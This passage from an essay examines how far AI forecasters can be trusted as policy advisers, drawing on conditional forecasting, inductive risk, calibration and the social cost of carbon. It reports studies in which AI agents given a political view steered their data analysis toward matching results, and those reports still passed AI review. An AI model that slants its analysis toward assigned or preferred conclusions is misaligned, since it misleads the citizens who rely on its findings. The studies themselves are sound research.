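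Scoring only the forecasts whose condition comes true creates a subtler problem. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely next year, and a legislature raises the minimum wage in 80 per cent of booms but only 20 per cent of slumps. Unemployment would be as follows:

| | With the rise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 5% | 4% |
| Slump | 9% | 8% |

The rise adds one point to unemployment in both a boom and a slump. But if the legislature passes it, there is probably a boom, so average unemployment is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8 per cent. If the legislature doesn't pass it, there is probably a slump, and the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2 per cent. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the rise cuts unemployment by 1.4 points.

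The voter needs the average over booms and slumps, weighted by how often each occurs, which is 7 per cent with the rise and 6 without it. An AI that published those numbers would score worse than one that published 5.8 and 7.2, since 5.8 is closer to what usually happens when the rise passes. A scoring rule that encourages honest answers to the conditional question therefore penalises the correct answer to the causal one.

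Conditional prediction markets, the core of Hanson's futarchy, face the same difficulty. Traders bet on what unemployment will be if the rise passes, and the market refunds their bets if it does not. The price therefore reflects only the circumstances in which the rise passes. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this the central objection to Hanson's scheme in a post called *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*. One of its examples is a market on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Traders might expect a low price because boards tend to fire chief executives when a company is in trouble, even if firing him would help.

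In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the bias exists but thought it manageable, because it arises when the people who decide know something that the traders do not. In the example above, the bias disappears if traders can see whether there is a boom before they trade. In a boom, they will price unemployment at 5 per cent with the rise and 4 without it, and the difference is the true effect of the rise. Hanson would therefore have insiders trade too, and have the government reject at random a small share of the proposals it would otherwise adopt, so that a rejection is no longer a sign of bad times.

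Dynomight argued that the problem can remain even if the decision is based on the market price. Suppose one road scheme will certainly save 6 lives, and another will save either 10 or none, with equal chances. The city will adopt whichever has the higher price on a set day, and traders expect a study to show before then whether the second scheme works. A bet on that scheme will stand only if the study is favourable, so traders value it at 10 lives now, although it saves 5 on average. The final price will be right, but anyone who acts on the current price will choose the scheme that saves fewer lives on average.

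Hanson's remedies are good where a government can use them, but legislators often know things that traders don't, and few governments will reject a popular law by lottery. I don't think the objection is fatal to futarchy, but it does mean that an AI's record on conditional questions doesn't yet show how well it predicts a law's effects.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected AIs to improve gradually and thought they still trailed the top superforecasters.

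They also suggested turning conditional forecasts into causal ones by adding more conditions. Asking separately about booms and slumps recovers the true one-point effect in the example above. Ten yes-or-no background conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel to forecast, but an AI could do it easily. The method fails if the AI leaves out a condition that matters, and only one combination ever occurs, so forecasts for the others can't be scored. According to Astral Codex Ten, no known study has tested how well the method works.

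The institute's researchers have found one setting where they can observe every alternative. In the strategy game Freeciv, they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This can show whether an AI can tell what a choice causes from what only accompanies it, but not whether it knows how an economy works, because the game's code determines every cause and effect in it.

### Too late or too rare

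Some forecasts have a clear answer that arrives too late to be useful. In July 2026 Alexander asked a forecasting AI how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it answered 7 per cent, partly because the United States does not routinely count colds across the population. Nobody can score the forecast until 2040, and perhaps not even then. By that time the company will have replaced the system many times, so the score will be for a forecaster that nobody uses any more.

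Rare events cause a different delay, because it can take many years of results to show which forecaster is better. In the earlier example, a town should build a flood wall if the yearly chance of a flood is above 8 per cent. Suppose one AI estimates 10 per cent, another estimates 5 per cent, and the truth is 10. The first AI's Brier score is better by 0.0925 in a year with a flood and worse by 0.0075 in a year without one, so it comes out ahead only if floods happen in more than 7.5 per cent of years. Over twenty years that takes at least two floods, and the chance of that is about 61 per cent. Even over a century, the chance that the first AI comes out ahead is only about 80 per cent, and the town has to decide about the wall now.

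In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that can be asked in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His main example was the harm done by very low doses of radiation. He calculated that detecting, with 95 per cent confidence, whether a dose of 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent would take about eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. He also included much of social science, because people vary and change too much for anyone to predict firmly how an individual will act.

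Trans-science matters here because none of Weinberg's examples depends on a value judgment. Whether the mice mutate more often, for instance, is a question of fact. He thought scientists' most useful contribution to such disputes was to say where science ends and trans-science begins, and that the public had a legitimate part in arguing about the rest. The boundary can move, because more computing power or a better theory of how radiation damages DNA might allow a confident estimate without eight billion mice. But confidence in the theory would have to come from other evidence, since the experiment needed to test the estimate directly would still be too large to run.

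### From scored to unscored questions

If an AI has beaten everyone on a thousand scored questions, that is still some reason to think it is better on the unscored ones too. Forecasting skill extends beyond the easiest cases. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which Hindustan Times describes, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. On a question that nobody can score, the AI's rivals have no relevant record either. If a minister with no forecasting record disputes the AI's forecast for 2050, the AI's success elsewhere is a modest reason to side with it.

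Forecasting questions can be scored only if they are short-term, clearly worded and well measured, so they are far from a random sample of the political questions that matter. An AI's better scores on them are therefore not strong evidence that it would do better on the rest. Past frequencies are most useful for these scorable questions, and AIs are very good at collecting past frequencies, but unprecedented policies have none to collect. According to Hindustan Times, a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, although AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

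Skilled forecasters can also fail in a single field without warning. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, within the year, and Alexander counts this among their failures. He suggests that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may work badly in this field. Others reply that these errors are all correlated, so they amount to one piece of bad luck. Either way, a legislator who wanted forecasts about AI policy could not rely on a good average record across all subjects.

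Short-term scores may do little to show whose long-term predictions are better. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, about dangers to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall, so their scores give no reason to prefer either estimate for 2100.

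The record is more useful for showing how an AI's lead changes as questions get harder to score. If the AI beats people by a wide margin on forecasts a week ahead, by less at three months and not at all at a year, nobody should expect it to beat them at ten years. If its lead holds steady, there is more reason to expect a lead at ten years too. Seeing this trend requires publishing separate scores for each time horizon and subject, because a single ranking combines them.

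### Trials, natural experiments and early signs

Randomised trials make it possible to check some causal forecasts. If a city picks 50 streets by lottery for a lower speed limit and leaves 50 similar ones alone, the difference in accidents estimates the limit's effect. An AI's forecast of that effect, published beforehand, can then be compared with the estimate. Hewitt and Willer's test of GPT-4 worked because experimenters had assigned people to conditions at random.

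Trial results are hardest to extend to the scale of political decisions. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned about 11,600 young pupils to classes of different sizes, and those in small classes learned more. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, schools had to hire thousands of extra teachers, many of them not fully qualified, and researchers could not establish a comparable gain. An AI could have predicted the Tennessee result perfectly and still misled California, because the teacher shortage arose only when schools across the state hired at once.

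When nobody will run a trial, a natural experiment can sometimes serve as a rough substitute. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise, and found no sign that it had cut jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher later examined payroll records and disputed this. A forecaster who had predicted job losses would have scored badly against the first study and better against the second. Researchers can therefore use natural experiments to grade an AI, but only after economists have agreed on the results, which they did not in this case.

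When an outcome takes years to appear, an analyst can score forecasts of a leading indicator, an early measure that is supposed to predict the later one. An AI might forecast how a nursery programme will change reading scores at seven, as a guide to earnings at forty. The score would test the reading forecast, but not the assumption that the gains last. A similar assumption failed in medicine. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. A trial in the late 1980s found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but that patients who took them were more likely to die.

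Researchers may also be able to test long-run forecasts on the past. An AI trained only on text written before 1990 could forecast the next thirty years, and researchers could score its forecasts in an afternoon. Hindustan Times reports that forecasting firms already replay past questions with snapshots of old data. Later knowledge is hard to keep out, since a model cannot reliably ignore what it has learned about how things turned out. A model trained only on old text would also be a different system from the one that advises the government.

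These remedies let people test more predictions, but not all of them. Suppose a voter asks an AI about a $15 minimum wage. Official statistics will soon show how many people earn less than $15 next year, so the AI's forecast of that number can be scored, leaving aside disputes over definitions and any effect the forecast itself has on employers. The number of jobs lost because of the law can only be estimated by comparison with places that did not adopt it, and economists may dispute the estimate for decades. Nobody can score a prediction about whether children whose parents got a raise will be healthier at fifty in time to help today's voter. All three questions belong to the empirical component, since none is about how much a job or a child's health matters. A voter who leaves that component to the AI relies on its record for the first answer, on a disputed method for the second and largely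 on trust for the third.

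## Values inside the analysis

A citizen who has to take an estimate largely on trust has good reason to ask how the analyst reached it. According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in deciding which scientific claims to accept. Values may guide a scientist's choice of topic or rule out a cruel experiment, but after that only the evidence should count. The division of labour between AI and citizens seems to need something like this ideal. An adviser that used its own values to reach its findings would be making some of the citizens' value judgments for them without telling anyone. The best-known argument against the ideal is that no scientist can live up to it, however honest.

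### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside weaker arguments. Critics of the ideal had pointed out that deciding to do science at all requires a value judgment, that choosing a problem does too, and that scientists have prejudices like everybody else. Defenders could answer that the first two decisions come before the research, and that scientists should keep their prejudices out of it. Rudner's own argument concerns the research itself:

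1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should demand much more evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill someone. He also asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now use the term inductive risk for the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, and the harm that follows from each error.

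Decision theory can make the fourth step exact. Suppose a town council must decide whether to accept that a factory solvent has reached its wells. If it accepts the claim and the claim is false, the town closes clean wells, at a cost F (a false alarm). If it rejects the claim and the claim is true, people drink the solvent, at a cost M (a miss). When the probability of contamination is p, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × M. Accepting is better when

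p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold for accepting the claim is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, the average harm is 0.8 if the council accepts the claim and 1.8 if it rejects it, so the council should accept it. A councillor who thinks the two mistakes equally bad has a threshold of 50 per cent and should reject it. The councillor and the council may agree about every chemical test and still disagree about whether the wells count as contaminated.

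### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. But he concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and leave other people to act on those probabilities.

His main example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Rudner's scientist has to decide whether the batch is free of it, but that decision depends on who will receive the vaccine. Suppose the chance of live virus is 5 per cent. A doctor might think infecting a child is 999 times as bad as discarding a good dose, so she would throw the batch away if the chance were above 0.1 per cent, and she does. A vet inoculating pet monkeys might think infection is only nine times as bad, which raises the threshold to 10 per cent, so he uses the batch. No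 single verdict suits them both, and applying the stricter standard to everyone would waste the vet's vaccine. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each of them can decide.

This is very close to the facts-only adviser. The AI would supply the 5 per cent, and the people who have to live with the mistakes would set the thresholds.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 5 per cent has thereby accepted the hypothesis that it is 5 per cent, so the question of how much evidence is enough arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations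 as laws without indicating how well confirmed they are.

Jeffrey was right that people can have degrees of belief without accepting claims about them. Someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without having considered how confident they are. But publishing a probability requires someone to decide when to stop checking it, and a careful scientist will check longer when lives depend on the number.

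In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining how they have to report their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, has its authors use "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. A scientist whose evidence supports anything from 85 to 93 per cent has to risk either overstating or understating the case, and which risk to take depends on which mistake would do more harm.

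### Rat livers and dioxin

Jeffrey's reply assumes that there is already a probability to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas looked at the choices that come before it. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers tried to protect science by separating how scientists discover ideas from how they justify them, and keeping values out of the justification. In a 2000 article, she argued that inductive risk affects even the collection and description of evidence.

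Her main case was dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching paper and making some herbicides. In a study published in 1978, researchers at Dow Chemical fed it to rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Another pathologist re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel did so in 1990 for the paper industry. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours, and the industry's panel found the fewest. Some of the slides were hard to classify. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed.

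An invented example shows how much the treatment of doubtful tumours can matter. Of fifty rats fed dioxin, 15 develop clear tumours and 10 develop doubtful ones. Of fifty rats not fed dioxin, 5 develop clear tumours and 2 develop doubtful ones. If the pathologist counts only the clear tumours, the cancer rates are 30 and 10 per cent, so dioxin adds 20 percentage points. If she also counts the doubtful ones, the rates are 50 and 14 per cent, and dioxin adds 36 points. A statistician who later calculates the probability that dioxin causes cancer has to use one of these sets of counts. The pathologist's choice therefore still affects the result, even if the statistician only reports the probability without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis.

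The scientists faced similar choices later in the analysis. The rats ate far more dioxin than people do, so the scientists had to extrapolate to low doses. They could assume that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose but never disappears, or that dioxin does no harm below some threshold. A regulator could ban very small traces under the first assumption and tolerate them under the second.

In a 2009 book, Douglas distinguished direct and indirect roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason for a choice, and an indirect role when it affects only how much evidence someone demands. If a pathologist calls a slide cancerous because she wants dioxin banned, her values play a direct role. If she cannot tell what the slide shows and calls it cancerous because missing a carcinogen would be worse than a false alarm, her values play an indirect role. Douglas thought the direct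 role legitimate when scientists choose what to study or rule out unethical methods, but not when they decide what the evidence shows.

The distinction is sound but hard to enforce, because both pathologists report the same tumour count and an outsider cannot tell which reason produced it. The indirect role can also become almost as powerful as the direct one when one error is considered much worse than the other. Somebody who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm will accept a claim of danger that has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. The public can object to that ratio only if the pathologist states it.

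### Hedged findings and the public's values

In a 2013 article defending the value-free ideal, the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that scientists can avoid risky verdicts by hedging their findings until no reasonable person would doubt them. They could report, for example, that a certain dose of dioxin would cause some number of extra cancers on the proportional model and none on the threshold model, and that the evidence rules out neither model. These two conditional findings and the admission of ignorance are about as certain as the everyday facts that everyone relies on without weighing the consequences of error. An analyst can report them without deciding whether to err on the side of protecting health or business.

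This answers Douglas better than Jeffrey's reply does, because it covers choices that have no probabilities attached. The pathologist can report 15 clear tumours and 10 doubtful ones. But a wider range, though less likely to be wrong, is also less useful to the person who has to act. An analyst who says that a minimum wage will eliminate between zero and ten million jobs will almost certainly be right, but the estimate won't help anyone decide. How much usefulness to give up for a lower risk of error again depends partly on what is at stake. A government with a deadline may also need a single figure, and a dioxin study involves far too many small choices to pass them all on to decision-makers.

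Where a choice is unavoidable, the analyst could use the public's values instead of their own. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder defended a version of this proposal in 2021. If citizens or their representatives think a missed carcinogen is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the pathologist should read doubtful slides with that ratio in mind, even if she would choose another. Schroeder had earlier raised the objection that this requires some scientists to support policy positions they strongly disagree with. That burden would be lighter for an AI adviser, which can analyse the data with one ratio and then with another. It would still be difficult to find the public's ratio, because people's answers about how much things matter depend a great deal on how the question is worded. If the public is split between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 9, the analyst should report both results, because an average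 of 5 might represent nobody's view.

### An AI that reports calibrated probabilities

Jeffrey could only hope that scientists would one day attach probabilities to everything. An AI can come much closer to doing so, which in some ways strengthens his reply. A pathologist normally has to mark each slide as cancerous or not, because a human team cannot carry every doubt through the rest of the analysis, but a computer can. If each doubtful slide in the invented study has a 40 per cent chance of showing cancer, the ten from exposed rats count as 4 tumours and the two from unexposed rats count as 0.8. The rates are then 38 and 11.6 per cent, so dioxin adds 26.4 points. If the 40 per cent is right, nobody has to choose between 20 and 36.

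Testing for calibration also catches one way of hiding values in a forecast. Suppose a developer trains a system to detect contaminated wells and, because misses are worse than false alarms, penalises its errors on contaminated wells nine times as heavily as its errors on clean ones. For wells with a true risk of 10 per cent, the system then gets its best training score by reporting

(9 × 0.1) ÷ (9 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 50 per cent

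A town that doesn't know this might apply its own 9-to-1 ratio to the forecasts and close any well rated above 10 per cent. It would then close wells with a true risk as low as about 1.2 per cent, because the same caution would be counted twice. Anyone who kept records would notice, since only a tenth of the wells rated at 50 per cent would turn out to contain solvent.

Calibration tests cannot detect a value judgment in the labels. A system trained on the stricter pathologist's labels would give exposed rats a 30 per cent chance of cancer, and a system trained on the other's would give them 50 per cent. Each would be perfectly calibrated when tested against its own pathologist. The 40 per cent estimate for doubtful slides has the same weakness, because it depends on somebody's later verdict on similar slides. And if pathologists disagree only about what to call a small growth, the dispute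 is about definition rather than evidence.

An average can also hide errors that matter. If an AI gives each of a thousand events an 8 per cent chance and 80 happen, it is calibrated overall. But if half the possible events were floods, and all 80 that happened were floods, then floods happened 16 per cent of the time. A town that acts only on risks of 10 per cent or more would have wrongly ignored them. Testers can check floods separately, but they cannot check every category, so they have to decide which errors would be serious enough to look for. Similarly, a system with few records from small towns may give them all the same average forecast, as the traffic engineers did with their road schemes. Whether to pay for better records from those towns depends on how much the residents' losses count.

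Rudner's regress also arises in practice. An AI can produce a probability without accepting anything, but a firm that releases the AI, or a government that adopts it, accepts that its probabilities are good enough to use. How good they need to be depends on the use, and doctors and vets may rely on the same release. Jeffrey's objection to a single verdict therefore applies to approving a general-purpose AI adviser, though a government could approve it for some uses and not others.

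Wording is easier to fix. "A small risk of contamination" and "a one in ten chance that your children are drinking solvent" can describe the same forecast, but an adviser can always give the number alongside the words. So an AI considerably strengthens Jeffrey's reply on the question of how much probability is enough, but it leaves much of Douglas's argument unanswered.

### Analysts' politics and their estimates

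Douglas's direct role would be a minor worry if analysts with different politics reached the same results. The largest test is *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), which gave research teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. No two teams made the same main decisions, and the organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

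Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reached a different conclusion from the same experiment. Their reanalysis covered 1,253 statistical models estimated by 158 researchers in 71 teams. Before seeing the data, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9 per cent were negative and 3.7 per cent positive, counting only statistically significant results. For pro-immigration teams, the shares were 2.8 and 5.9 per cent.

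The 2022 analysis tested for an effect of ideology while holding the teams' statistical choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argued that this hides the effect, because ideology influences the results through those choices. Similarly, comparing only drivers travelling at the same speed would hide the effect of being in a hurry on arrival times. Five choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the two camps. One was whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or by net migration each year (the flow). Other participants, who graded the research designs without seeing the results, gave moderate teams the highest marks.

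Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reported in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that the finding depended on a coding error that effectively excluded four teams whose results went against it. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that their conclusions needed no correction.

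Some of the disagreement is about which background factors to adjust for. The unadjusted gap between the two camps' average estimates was small, at 0.033. Adjustment raised it to 0.085, mainly by accounting for team members' academic disciplines. Borjas and Breznau consider this adjustment necessary because disciplines differ in politics and methods. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a 2026 blog post that takes the critics' side, their critics reply that an effect which appears only after adjustment needs a justification that the paper does not give. The critics tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 versions and found a significant effect in 88 per cent, using a looser standard of significance.

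Two pairs of researchers analysed the same data on whether analysts' political views bias their results and reached opposite answers. The variation among the original teams' results is not in dispute, and it is troubling by itself. The link with politics is unproven, because only nine teams were anti-immigration and researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned.

### AI agents with the same data

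In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the immigration survey data and a short paragraph describing a pro- or anti-immigration view, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. The gap between the two groups was 0.020, or 72 per cent of the 0.028 that the researchers give for human teams. The human figure comes from the disputed experiment, so the 72 per cent deserves little weight, but this does not affect the gap between the agents. Smaller gaps of the same kind remained even when the researchers scrambled the immigration figures so that there was no real effect to find.

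The logs showed that the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, then drifted further apart with each round. One anti-immigration agent recorded a negative association as a consistent finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed a similar result to differences between countries and began adjusting for them. The gap widened again when the agents chose which result to report. Pro-immigration agents relied more on migration flows, which tended to give positive results, and less on stocks, which tended to give negative ones.

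In Douglas's terms, the assigned opinion played a direct role, but no step looked improper by itself. Of the 160 reports on this and three other questions, 86 per cent passed a review by another AI, and most human experts approved 78 per cent of a sample. Inspecting an adviser's final report is therefore a poor way to find out whether the adviser kept its values out of the analysis.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found less cause for concern about opinions alone. Across nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, describing a hypothesis to the AI as plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often it found support. Telling it to look for supporting evidence had a much larger effect. The proportion of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most insistent instructions, and screening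 out invalid analyses reduced the difference without removing it. The two studies may differ because Miao and colleagues had every agent search through 100 models, which gives an opinion far more opportunity to affect the search. If so, this matters for policy advice, since a diligent adviser would also try many models.

Agents without assigned opinions also disagree. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models gave different results on a single task when rerun with identical settings. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock-market fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of growth in trading volume spanned more than ten percentage points a year, and 95 per cent of the variation came from whether an agent counted dollars or shares. Two versions of the AI model Claude consistently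 favoured different measures, so a government that chooses a supplier may also be choosing an analytical style.

Agreement among AIs offers little reassurance either. The agents considered a narrower range of methods than human teams do, so they may agree because they share habits. Written reviews by other AIs left the spread of the agents' results almost unchanged. The spread narrowed sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports.

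The same speed and low cost allow a remedy, which is to run all the defensible analyses and publish all the results. This is close to Betz's advice, with machines doing the work. Gao and Xiao had agents list the analytical choices available in ten published studies and discard the invalid ones before calculating anything. The share of valid analyses in which the published finding kept its direction and stayed statistically significant ranged from 78 per cent for one study's main result to zero for two studies. The work cost tens of dollars per paper.

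Miao and colleagues did something similar for immigration and welfare. Of the 4,392 analyses that passed review, 71 per cent gave a negative effect. That figure is a share of the analyses the agents happened to run, not the probability that immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Suppose 90 per cent of analyses using stocks give a negative effect and 30 per cent of those using flows do. If 60 analyses in a hundred use stocks, 66 are negative. If only 40 do, 54 are negative, even though there is no new evidence about immigration. Someone has to decide how much each kind of analysis should count, and here the decision depends partly on what the citizen wants to know. A voter who worries about how many immigrants already live in the country needs the analyses of stocks, and one who worries about how fast people are arriving needs the analyses of flows.

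## Choosing what to measure and report

In almost every report, advisers face choices like the one between stocks and flows of immigrants. They choose which effects to count, over what period and against what baseline, so they can say only true things and still steer people. Suppose a town asks whether to close its high street to cars. The shops would lose £2 million of sales in the first year but gain £6 million over ten. Accidents would fall by a fifth from last year's level, although half of that fall would have happened anyway as cars became safer. Traffic on nearby streets would rise. An adviser could make closure look foolish by reporting only the shops' first year, or wise by reporting only the fall in accidents compared with last year.

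### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the net harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. Governments use it to decide whether cutting emissions is worth the cost. If a tonne does $190 of harm and a rule can prevent that emission for $100, the benefit exceeds the cost. To estimate the figure, economists forecast population, income and emissions, work out how much an extra tonne would warm the climate, and put a price on the damage in each later year. They then add up the damage, reducing its value for each year of delay at a rate called the discount rate.

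Economists often set this rate with a rule named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less just because it comes later. Aversion to inequality, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the person receiving it gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The growth rate of consumption per person, g, belongs in the rule because, in a growing economy, the people who suffer the damage will be richer than those who pay to prevent it.

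In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a pure time preference of 0.1 per cent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, which gives a rate of 1.4 per cent. The American economist William Nordhaus criticised the review the next year. He preferred a time preference of 1.5 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. If each rate stays constant, damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth this much today:

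- Stern: $1 trillion ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰ = about $249 billion
- Nordhaus: $1 trillion ÷ 1.055¹⁰⁰ = about $5 billion

A government using Stern's rate should therefore be willing to pay about fifty times as much to prevent the same damage. Stern recommended deep, immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus wanted modest cuts at first and tighter limits later. When Nordhaus put Stern's assumptions about time and inequality into his own climate model, the recommended near-term carbon tax rose roughly tenfold.

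### Is the discount rate a fact or a value?

Nordhaus thought that economists should base the discount rate on the returns people actually earn on investments. Suppose the world could prevent the $1 trillion of damage by spending $249 billion today. If it invested that money at 5.5 per cent instead, it would have about $53 trillion in a century, enough to compensate the victims fifty times over. He also objected that Stern had adopted "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and replaced the preferences people show in markets with his own.

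The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta found a different fault. In a simple economy where investments return 4 per cent, a society with Stern's values should save (r − δ) ÷ (η × r) of its income, which is (4 − 0.1) ÷ 4, or 97.5 per cent. Nobody thinks people should live on a fortieth of their income for their descendants' sake. Stern's defenders answered that the example leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer without any saving and so reduces how much people should save.

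People who consider the rate a moral quantity point out that nobody is setting up the $249 billion fund. Future people who lose their homes to the sea gain nothing from the fact that somebody could have compensated them. Interest rates reflect how people alive today trade their own spending now against their own spending later, and the unborn take no part in those trades. Market rates also differ, with shares returning far more than government bonds, so an economist still has to decide which rate applies to climate damage. Ramsey himself called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

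Both sides are right about part of the rate. Investment returns and future growth are matters of fact. Whether market behaviour should determine how much people not yet born count is a moral question, and Nordhaus's reasons for answering yes, which concern respect for people's choices, are moral too. The discount rate is therefore a mixed quantity in Alexandrova's sense, but its factual and moral parts can be separated fairly cleanly. The table shows what the $1 trillion is worth today under each economist's values, for three growth forecasts.

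| | No growth | Growth of 1.3% | Growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's values (δ = 0.1%, η = 1) | $905 billion | $249 billion | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus's values (δ = 1.5%, η = 2) | $226 billion | $18 billion | $5 billion |

An AI could tell citizens which column to use, and citizens could choose the row. Nordhaus discounts the future mostly because he expects future people to be much richer. If they turn out no richer than people today, his own values imply paying $226 billion, almost as much as Stern would have paid on his original forecast. A better growth forecast might therefore greatly narrow the policy dispute without changing anyone's mind about ethics.

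People can also agree on a rate for different reasons. In 2018, Moritz Drupp and three other economists published a survey of about 200 experts. The median recommended rate was 2 per cent, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable, but they disagreed much more about its components.

### The EPA's estimates

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out its most recent method in the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). It used three starting rates, based on observed interest rates, and let them decline over time because future interest rates are uncertain. It used the Ramsey rule too, but picked the values of δ and η that would reproduce the market data, so they don't represent anyone's moral view. The estimates, in 2020 dollars per tonne, are these:

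| Year of emission | Starting rate 2.5% | Starting rate 2.0% | Starting rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

The government's previous central figure for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $51, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, according to an EPA (2024) presentation to Vermont's climate council. At 2.5 per cent, the old method gave $76 and the new one gives $120, an increase of nearly 60 per cent that comes mostly from newer climate science and damage estimates. The rest of the rise from $51 to $190 comes from lowering the rate. Proportionally, the lower rate contributed roughly twice as much as everything else, though the comparison is inexact because the old rates did not decline over time.

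Estimates of climate damage also depend on the emissions baseline. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) questioned how the EPA could triple its estimate of the damage per tonne while projecting less than a third of the total emissions it had projected earlier. The harm from one more tonne does depend on how much else people emit, because extra warming usually does more damage in a hotter world. But the EPA also changed its discount rates and damage estimates, which raised the figure by more than the cleaner baseline lowered it. Readers could not have separated these effects from the final number alone.

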